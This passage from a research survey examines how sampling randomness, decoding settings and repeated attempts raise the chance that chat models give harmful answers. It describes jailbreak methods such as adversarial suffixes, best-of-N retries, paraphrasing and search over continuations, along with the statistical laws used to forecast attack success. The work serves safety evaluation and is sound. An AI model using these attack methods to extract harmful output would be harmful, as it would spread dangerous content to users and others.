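Sampling makes a random draw at every token. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being a mistake, and the model never corrected one, a 500-token answer would contain at least one mistake with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. For a 1,000-token answer, the probability would be about 63%.

Real models do better because these assumptions fail. A model can correct a mistake a few sentences later. Mistakes also cluster, since one tends to lead to more, so the same number of bad tokens spoils fewer answers. The risk also differs from token to token.

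Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next tokens a model has at each step. They calculated this number, called the branching factor, as e raised to the average entropy per token. It was typically two to five times higher for base models than for the chat models made from them, and at the start of an answer the difference could be as large as 12 versus 1.2. The branching factor usually fell over the course of an answer in both kinds of model. When the team replaced the preceding text with random tokens, it rose sharply and then fell again, so unexpected text can reopen choices late in an answer.

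SFT accounts for much of the difference. In one openly published series of models, SFT lowered the branching factor on story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and then either DPO or RLHF lowered it only to 2.17. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, however, DPO narrowed the choices more than SFT did. Still, an SFT-only model can already have far fewer ways to go wrong by chance than its base model.

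### How much quality varies between samples

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy answers with samples drawn at temperature 1 without top-p. They ran GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of 164 programming problems) 128 times each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column gives the gap between the best and worst runs in percentage points.

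| Model and test | Greedy | Average of samples | Best minus worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 67.6 | 64.4 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, HumanEval | 58.5 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct, GSM8K | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct, HumanEval | 67.7 | 48.2 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 84.5 | 83.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval | 89.6 | 84.1 | 11.0 |

Compared with greedy decoding, sampling nearly halved Llama's score on the programming problems. The choice of decoding rule mattered much less on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, which give a model fewer chances to go wrong. On AlpacaEval, a set of fairly easy open-ended requests, most models did slightly better with sampling.

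Whole-test scores understate how much chance affects single answers, because good and bad draws on different questions cancel out. On one GSM8K question, Qwen2 7B got the right answer with greedy decoding but a wrong one in 89% of its samples. For Llama on GSM8K, Song and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.5 points between run scores, but independent draws could produce at most 1.3. That limit is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions and p is the average score. Something common to a whole run, possibly a shared random seed, must have shifted many answers together.

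The same study found that DPO and similar methods reduced the spread on most tests. But the researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already gone through preference training, so the result shows the effect of additional preference training and doesn't cover SFT-only models.

Yang and colleagues varied temperature and top-p on science and maths questions. Going from temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 to temperature 1 without top-p had these effects on accuracy:

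| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |

Yang and colleagues report that chat models typically lose under 10%, though the 8B Instruct model is an exception. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) had already reported that chat models depend less on the decoding method than base models do. The most relevant model is the one in the last row, which DeepSeek trained with SFT alone on reasoning written by a larger model. It lost less than the preference-trained model of the same size. An SFT-only model can therefore be fairly steady under sampling, at least when it has had far more training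 data than LIMA and reasons at length before it answers.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It used the Tülu models, whose developers released versions after SFT, after DPO and, for Tülu 3, after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks, and a program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. The models also wrote stories from 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini graded their quality.

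Models trained with reinforcement learning produced a larger share of valid programs than SFT-only models, with an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) of 3.19. For DPO alone, the effect was 0.51 and not statistically significant. On stories, both kinds of preference-trained model scored clearly higher than SFT-only models, with effects of 1.52 for DPO and 5.79 for reinforcement learning. These effect sizes compare averages across models and prompt formats, so they show that the lead was consistent but not how many fewer bad samples a user would get.

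This suggests that SFT-only models give more samples that don't fulfill the request, which supports the first half of the limitation reported in LIMA. The support is indirect because the Tülu developers used hundreds of times as many SFT examples as Zhou and colleagues.

### The first sample and the best of many

Researchers who study reasoning use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare what the model can do with what it does reliably. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all problems.

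A model can lead when each problem gets one attempt (k = 1) and trail when k is larger. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the second model leads 60% to 10%. With nine, the first solves about 61% of the problems, and the second still solves 60%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is correct. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

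Lucky guesses could produce such a result, since a model can reach a correct maths answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that this training makes a model more efficient at finding good answers it could already produce, but adds no new ones and sometimes loses old ones.

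The claim about efficiency has held up well. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and 23.5% of its single samples were correct. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) nearly matches the first-attempt results of reinforcement learning without any training. Its method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer to favor answers that have a high overall probability under the base model. Better decoding can evidently make up for some missing training, though it takes more computation per answer.

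Researchers still disagree about whether training makes a model lose solutions or gain new ones. In one small experiment on Qwen3-14B, reported in *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first try, by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64, the share solved within 64 tries, from 0.667 to 0.633. *What Broke & Why* calls this result decisive, but on a 30-problem test the drop in pass@64 would be a difference of one problem. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model improved on both pass@1, from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256, from 94.5% to 96.9%.

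*Ring-Zero* (2026), a study of a trillion-parameter model, may reconcile some of these results. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing, so results could depend on when in training a model is tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a reason for the plateau: a problem that the model never solves in training earns no reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. It argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this limit.

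None of this work tests RLHF on open-ended requests, and many of the comparisons start from a base model without SFT. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) does compare the two methods and finds that reinforcement learning removes incorrect lines of reasoning while SFT adds correct ones. If that carries over to ordinary chat, a model with SFT alone could produce good answers but would still sample bad ones too often, which is close to what *LIMA* describes.

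### Refusals that change between draws

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed measurement of this kind for safety. Larsen tested four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no adversarial wording added. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

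The stability index of a prompt is the share of its answers that carry the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N.

One request for copyrighted text, for example, drew 11 partial answers, 7 full answers and 2 refusals, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen called a prompt unstable if its index was below 0.8. The percentages below are the shares of prompts whose label changed at least once.

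| Model | Across all 20 settings | Five greedy runs | Five runs at temperature 1 | Mean index, 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 0.944 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 0.938 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.938 |

Most prompts got the same label every time, and between 6.7% and 12.0% were unstable, depending on the model. Many of the changes were mild. On average, 24.9% of prompts changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal. The lower figure better indicates how often chance decides whether a user gets a fully harmful answer.

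Models fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs, or 13%. For half of those 454 pairs, Larsen estimated an average of two or fewer tries before the first compliance, so on many of these prompts the model complied about half the time.

Greedy decoding can still give different answers to the same prompt because computers round their sums, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles a different batch of requests. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the answers diverge. At temperature 0, Llama gave exactly the same text five times for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

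The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. This happened for 1 of the 643 Llama prompts and 9 of the 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts whose five greedy answers were all identical. Larsen concludes that at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy changes came from the judge alone. At the same rate, the judge would account for about 51 changes across all 876 prompts, although prompts with identical answers may not be typical. The greedy column is therefore an upper limit on how much the models' own decisions changed.

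A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the first on 89.1% of the answers that both had labelled. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the share of prompts that changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that fall may come from dropping borderline answers, which are the most likely to change.

The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted material. Of 112 such prompts, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough. But reproducing song lyrics is much less clearly harmful than most of the other requests in these collections, so the headline figure of 18–28% probably overstates how unstable the models are on dangerous requests.

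A single answer is still a poor guide to how a model handles borderline prompts. For Llama, one randomly chosen answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers on 92.5% of prompts. At that rate, a safety check like LIMA's, with one answer to each of 30 prompts, would give about two labels that differ from the model's usual behaviour. The error could be larger for a lightly tuned model, but Larsen's study includes no SFT-only model, so it can't show whether preference training makes refusals more consistent.

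### Higher temperature and harm

Random sampling made one attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat much more successful. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that uses the model's token probabilities to search for an adversarial suffix. Its success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. The paper's main test set has 50 requests, so this would be a rise from 1 success to 10. The counts are small, but the difference is hard to attribute to noise. The two-token example also predicts such a rise when a prompt has narrowed the gap without closing it.

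The effect of temperature depended on the attack. A second method, in which another language model rewrites the request, showed no clear trend with temperature. With a third, success rates were similar across different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) at temperature 0, but diverged as temperature rose.

On plain harmful requests, Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, and suggests that the answers became too incoherent to help. The decoding formula allows another explanation, which is that a higher temperature makes unlikely openings more common, including refusals of prompts the model usually answers. If the complying token leads by 3 logits, its probability falls from 100% under greedy decoding to 95.3% at temperature 1. The overall effect then depends on how many prompts the model usually answers and how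 many it usually refuses. Larsen's figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Greedy decoding gives more consistent answers than sampling, but not always safer ones. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists testing with greedy decoding alone among the common flaws of safety research. Chat services that sample their answers may behave differently from the model in the test.

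### Harmful answers under top-k and top-p

In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can give a harmful answer at all under a given decoding rule. Their program first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible continuations for up to ten minutes, guided by a judge's scores. It tries the permitted tokens evenly at the start of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin. The discovery rate is the share of prompts for which the program finds a harmful answer.

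For Llama 3.1 8B, the search succeeded on 24.2% of 128 harmful requests under the model's default settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9), and on more than 90% under top-k with k = 5, 10 and 20. Lin and colleagues explain that when a model strongly favours refusal, top-p discards nearly all the alternatives while top-k always keeps some, as in the two-token example. For 30 of the prompts, the search failed under the default settings but succeeded under every other setting they tried.

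A discovery rate is the share of prompts for which the search found a harmful answer, not the chance that a user meets one. To count, an answer had to be at least one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical answer of the same length. The paper describes this as a jailbreak that might appear once in 10,000 answers, but any particular long answer is extremely improbable, so one found this way could be far rarer than that. The default figure may also understate how many prompts have a sufficiently likely harmful answer, because the search ran out of time on 69.5% of prompts and ruled out such an answer for only about 6%.

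The search also found more harmful answers than greedy decoding did on adversarial prompts. On one set, Qwen 3 8B gave harmful answers to 13.3% of prompts under greedy decoding, while the search found harmful answers for 46.9%. Many attacks that fail under greedy decoding therefore still make harmful answers easier to reach.

Training can close these paths. The team tested a model that had gone through latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activity while training it to stay safe. The discovery rate was 0% under default decoding and 2.3% under top-k decoding with k = 5.

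Lin and colleagues also tested an SFT-only model, Vicuna v1.5 7B, which has the same base model as Llama-2-7B-Chat. Repeated sampling under each model's default settings found harmful answers for 91.4% of prompts with Vicuna and 3.9% with the preference-trained Llama. The two models differ in tuning data as well as method, so the gap can't be attributed to preference training alone. Luck in sampling doesn't explain most of the gap either, because beam search, which follows the most probable continuations without random draws, still found harmful answers for 84.4% of the prompts with Vicuna.

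## How risk grows when the same prompt is asked many times

Let p be a prompt's harm probability, meaning the chance that one sampled answer to it is harmful. If the samples are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99.9% after 1,000. These attempts can be spread across many users. A service that answers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will give one harmful answer a day on average.

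### Why the average is not enough

Safety tests cover many requests, and each has its own p. ASR@N is the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer in N attempts. For K requests, its expected value is

ASR@N = (1/K) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N].

This is the pass@k formula with "harmful" in place of "correct". As with pass@k, two models with the same single-attempt rate can differ widely over many attempts. Suppose both have an ASR of 1% on a single attempt. In the first model, every request has a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, so 63% of requests get at least one harmful answer within 100 attempts. In the second, 1% of requests always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 1% however many attempts are made.

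Real models fall between these extremes. The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p rises, so for a given average p, ASR@N is highest when every request has that same p. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on ASR@N, and the single-attempt ASR is the lower limit. The gap between the two can be very large.

Sampling a prompt repeatedly reduces uncertainty about its risk, but slowly. If none of N answers is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a single answer is harmful is roughly 3/N. Getting 100 harmless answers is still compatible with a 3% chance of harm per answer, and getting 10,000 is compatible with a 0.03% chance.

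### Ten thousand answers to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection, added no adversarial wording, and drew 10,000 answers to each from five chat models at temperature 1. A small judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they took one greedy answer per request.

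| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, that is a rise from 1 request to 56. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 would look about equally safe in a greedy test, but after 10,000 samples Phi-4 had failed on far fewer requests than the other two. Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after about 1,000 samples.

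Some of the rise comes from replacing greedy decoding with sampling, not from repeating the prompt. A top-p limit, which discards unlikely opening tokens, would probably have lowered the figures.

Judge errors also matter at this scale. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail even with a model that never gave a harmful answer. Only 17.9% of Olmo's requests got a flag, so the judge's error rate on Olmo's answers can't have been much above one in 50,000, unless the errors clustered on a few requests. The rate could be higher on another model's answers.

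Angell and colleagues call all five models "safety-finetuned" but don't say how they were trained. At least two had preference training. Olmo's developers used DPO and then reinforcement learning for its Instruct line, and Biroli (2026) reports in *Escaping Alignment* that Llama-3.1's developers used DPO. Preference training evidently leaves some harmful answers possible, as the exact solution for the preference objective predicts. If the other three models also had preference training, the range from 17.9% to 99.5% would mean that preference-trained models differ widely.

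The study includes no SFT-only model, so it can't show whether SFT alone does worse. Repeating a prompt can't raise the rate of harmful answers as much in a model that often fails on the first attempt. Lima-7B, the small model that Meade and colleagues tuned on LIMA's data, gave harmful answers to 63% of plain requests under greedy decoding, so repeated sampling could raise that rate by at most 37 percentage points.

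### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

Measuring a small probability by plain sampling takes many samples. If p is the probability of a harmful answer and N is the number of samples, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(pN)). When p is one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 samples contains one harmful answer on average, and the standard error is about as large as p itself. Reducing it to 10% of p takes about a million samples for that one prompt.

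Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, an old method for estimating the chance of rare events. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration:

p ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · π(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x).

Here k is the number of samples, π and q are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to answer yᵢ, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples from the altered model would give about 50 harmful answers to average over, while 500 from the original would probably include none.

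The method works well only if the altered copy gives the same kind of harmful answers as the original. If the alteration is too strong, most samples are texts the original would almost never write. These get tiny weights, so a few chance samples dominate the estimate. To make the copy, the team weakened an internal pattern of activity linked to refusal. They could also mix the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Switching back makes sense if safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found. The team chose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

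The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 plain samples had produced no harmful answer, so it can't confirm estimates far below that level. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

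Testers could use importance sampling to measure some answers that fail the request, as well as unsafe ones. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate how often leading questions drew flattery or invented facts from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 20 questions for each fault. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer fault.

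### Harmless changes of wording

Each of these probabilities applies to one exact wording of a request. To test how much the wording matters, the team had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. It refused to paraphrase the other four, which concerned biosecurity. Many of the paraphrases shifted the harm probability by several orders of magnitude, though none was intended as an attack on the tested model.

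For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the table gives the estimates for the original wording and for the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B would take millions of attempts with the original wording, but on average fewer than four with the worst paraphrase, which has a 0.28 chance of producing one on each try. A user who picked one of the 25 paraphrases at random would therefore have at least a 1.1% chance (0.28/25) of a harmful answer on a single try, about 86,000 times the chance with the original wording.

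Picking the worst of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the effect, since the highest one may be high partly because of error. But when the team drew ordinary samples for the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner. The examples make LIMA's distinction between an unlucky sample and an adversarial prompt less clear, because a user who isn't trying to break the model can turn a negligible risk into a large one by choosing different words.

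### A law for repeated attempts

To predict ASR@N without making all N attempts, we need to know how harm probabilities vary across requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1),

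and its average is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density piles up near zero, so many requests are very hard to break.

A request with harm probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives an exact result, and for large N it simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that have never failed therefore shrinks as a power of N. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts divide that share by 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

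Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation and did not fit them to any particular model. These values give an average harm probability of 9.1%. The table compares the Beta model with the two extremes described earlier, both set to the same average.

| Attempts | All requests have the same p | Beta model | Some always fail, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
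| 10 | 61% | 41% | 9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% | 9% |

These are exact values, and the simplified law gives 73% for the Beta model at 100 attempts. Half the rise comes within the first dozen or so attempts, and the hardest requests take many more to succeed. The formula from Feng and colleagues implies that risk grows slowly when α is small. Halving the share of requests that have not yet succeeded takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is about 6 times as many when α is 0.4 and 32 times when it is 0.2. Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, which contradicts their formula.

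To test the law, the researchers sent 159 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini. They used three attacks, which were random changes to the letters, suffixes written by a model trained for the purpose, and rewrites by a reasoning model. Two models, three attacks and two judges made 12 combinations. Each attempt draws a new version of the request and a new answer, so p is an average over versions. The researchers estimated α from 100 attempts per request and predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts.

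The Beta model's predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The simpler method puts each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, so it assigns zero risk to any request that never failed in 100 attempts. For GPT-4.1-mini under random letter changes, the true figure was 92.6%, while the Beta model predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

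The ranking of attacks also changed with repetition. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes were less successful than trained suffixes on the first attempt but overtook them by the fifteenth. A tester who tried each request only once would have wrongly concluded that trained suffixes were the greater danger.

### A rival law in which the exponent drifts

Biroli disputes that ASR@N follows a fixed power of N, and offers a model from the physics of particles that escape from traps. Every request has a barrier A that protects it. Each random version of the request adds a further barrier H, which is low for some versions and high for others. The chance that one answer is harmful is

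p = e^(−A − H/T),

with a cap at 1, where T is the sampling temperature. A higher temperature therefore helps an answer over the second barrier but not the first. With the barriers measured at temperature 1, this assumption predicted harm rates at four other temperatures with 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than a version in which temperature acts on both.

The risk from repeated attempts depends on each request's average harm probability over its versions. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of this average is roughly normally distributed across requests. Extremely hard requests are therefore rarer than under the Beta model, so the share of requests that have not yet produced harm falls at an increasing rate. The local exponent measures this rate: a value of 0.5 means that 1% more attempts reduce the share by about 0.5%.

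Biroli measured this risk for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 requests, with up to 10,000 versions of each. Two judge models, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, labelled the answers.

| Attempts | Granite labels | HarmBench labels | Trap model fitted to HarmBench labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
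| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The Beta model can also produce a rising exponent. Under that model, the local exponent is about αN/(N + β), which climbs until N is much larger than β and then levels off at α. Feng and colleagues usually found β below 2, so the exponent should level off within a few dozen attempts. Biroli's exponents were still rising at 3,000 attempts, which favours the trap model unless β was very large for the language model and attack tested.

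To decide between the two models, researchers would need to see whether the exponent eventually levels off, which takes many requests as well as many attempts. In any finite set, only the hardest request eventually survives. From then on, the surviving share falls exponentially and the local exponent rises sharply, whichever model is right. With Granite labels, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached this stage after only about 100 attempts, even with 400 requests. A set of several thousand requests would show the true curve over more attempts.

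The trap model also made better predictions. Biroli fitted both models to the first 100 versions of each request and predicted the surviving share at up to 10,000. With Granite labels, the trap model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. It was also more accurate with the stricter HarmBench labels and on requests that Biroli had left out of the fit. Such errors look small when expressed as success rates, since doubling the surviving share from 1% to 2% lowers the ASR only from 99% to 98%. They matter more for estimating how many attempts the hardest requests will take to succeed.

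These tests provide less evidence about realistic attacks. In most of them, Biroli added random noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which an ordinary user can't do. The trap model also fitted the results of a check with random letter changes well, but that check covered only one language model and 100 requests. Feng and colleagues used attacks that need no access to the model's internals, but stopped at 1,000 attempts. Their simpler law may be good enough for forecasts over that range.

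Biroli set the noise level separately for each chat model, aiming for a typical harm rate of 1–5%, so the fitted barriers can't be used to rank Llama, Gemma and Qwen against each other. At the one noise level shared by the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model gave a harmful answer to a typical request in roughly half of attempts, and the chat model did so in about 1%. Training therefore cut the rate about fortyfold, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training. The ratio could also change with the noise level. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, doubling the noise from the lowest level tested raised the typical rate from 0.1% to 4.5%.

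### From a small test to a large deployment

A deployed model receives mostly different prompts, not one prompt repeated. If n prompts each get one answer, the chance that at least one answer is harmful is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A few prompts with a high p can largely determine this product, and a small test may include none of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test with no failures so far to estimate how bad the worst prompts will be.

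The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful answer, and Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, and fits this relationship to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when n grows tenfold, so the method predicts that Q(10,000) is 10⁻² and Q(100,000) is 10⁻¹. A model that showed no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 prompts would then give them about one time in ten on the riskiest prompt in a deployment of 100,000.

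Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts would produce a harmful response. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

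The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed by a lot. The method tended to overestimate the risk. It underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

For most of these tests, the team measured the probability of one particular harmful text, or of a keyword in it, because that takes a single calculation. This can understate the risk, since a model could give the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any answer that a judge labels harmful. From the estimates for 30% of their paraphrases, they closely predicted the chance of meeting a high-risk prompt among the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because a random split can put paraphrases of the same request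 in both groups.

Both methods assume that the test prompts resemble those users will send. Jones and colleagues simulate people who don't adapt to the model's replies, but a determined attacker would learn from each refusal.

### How the judge changes the result

Asking the same prompt many times increases the effect of the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, a request that never gets a harmful answer will still count as a successful attack within N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. An error rate of 0.7% would produce an apparent ASR of only 0.7% with one answer per request, but 50% after 100 attempts.

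Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how large the effect can be. They sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 unmodified harmful requests from AdvBench, 100 times each at temperature 0.8, and scored the results in several ways.

| How they decided that a request had failed | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| At least one answer contained no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
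| A classifier trained on human preferences flagged the selected answer | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B judged an answer specific and convincing enough to help | 50% |
| An author read the answers, without fixed criteria | about 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automatic methods had given 0%. The keyword method reached 100% partly because some answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, since the test was small and the 95% interval around 50% runs from about 37% to 63%.

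Even 42% is surprisingly high for this model, given that Lin and colleagues found harmful answers for only 3.9% of prompts when they sampled it repeatedly under its default settings. The two teams used different requests, decoding settings and judges, and any of these could explain the gap. Still, Nguyen and colleagues' reading of the answers makes it unlikely that this preference-trained model always refuses plain requests.

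Judges can disagree even more about answers to randomly altered requests. On the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli found that Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as harmful and the HarmBench classifier 0.3%. Biroli also hand-labelled 500 answers from a second, smaller run without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged.

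The errors were worst on the hardest requests, which matter most for predictions at large N. On the 20 hardest, only 2 of the 97 labelled answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful, so the Granite curve for those requests mainly measures how often the judge makes mistakes. This is a good reason to trust the HarmBench column in the table of exponents more than the Granite one.

Both judges also missed harm in 3 of 96 answers that they had both passed. They passed 3.8 million of the 4 million answers in that run, so at the same rate they would have missed about 120,000 harmful answers, roughly four times as many as they correctly flagged between them. This estimate rests on three answers and a broad definition of harm that included partial and garbled help. Even so, a strict judge doesn't guarantee that the true rate of harm is lower than the measured one.

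Better judges won't remove every disagreement, because definitions of success also differ. An answer that describes a crime vaguely breaks a rule against helping but may be useless to a criminal. An ASR@N is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used, and comparisons are safest between models scored by the same judge.

### Retraining against repeated attempts

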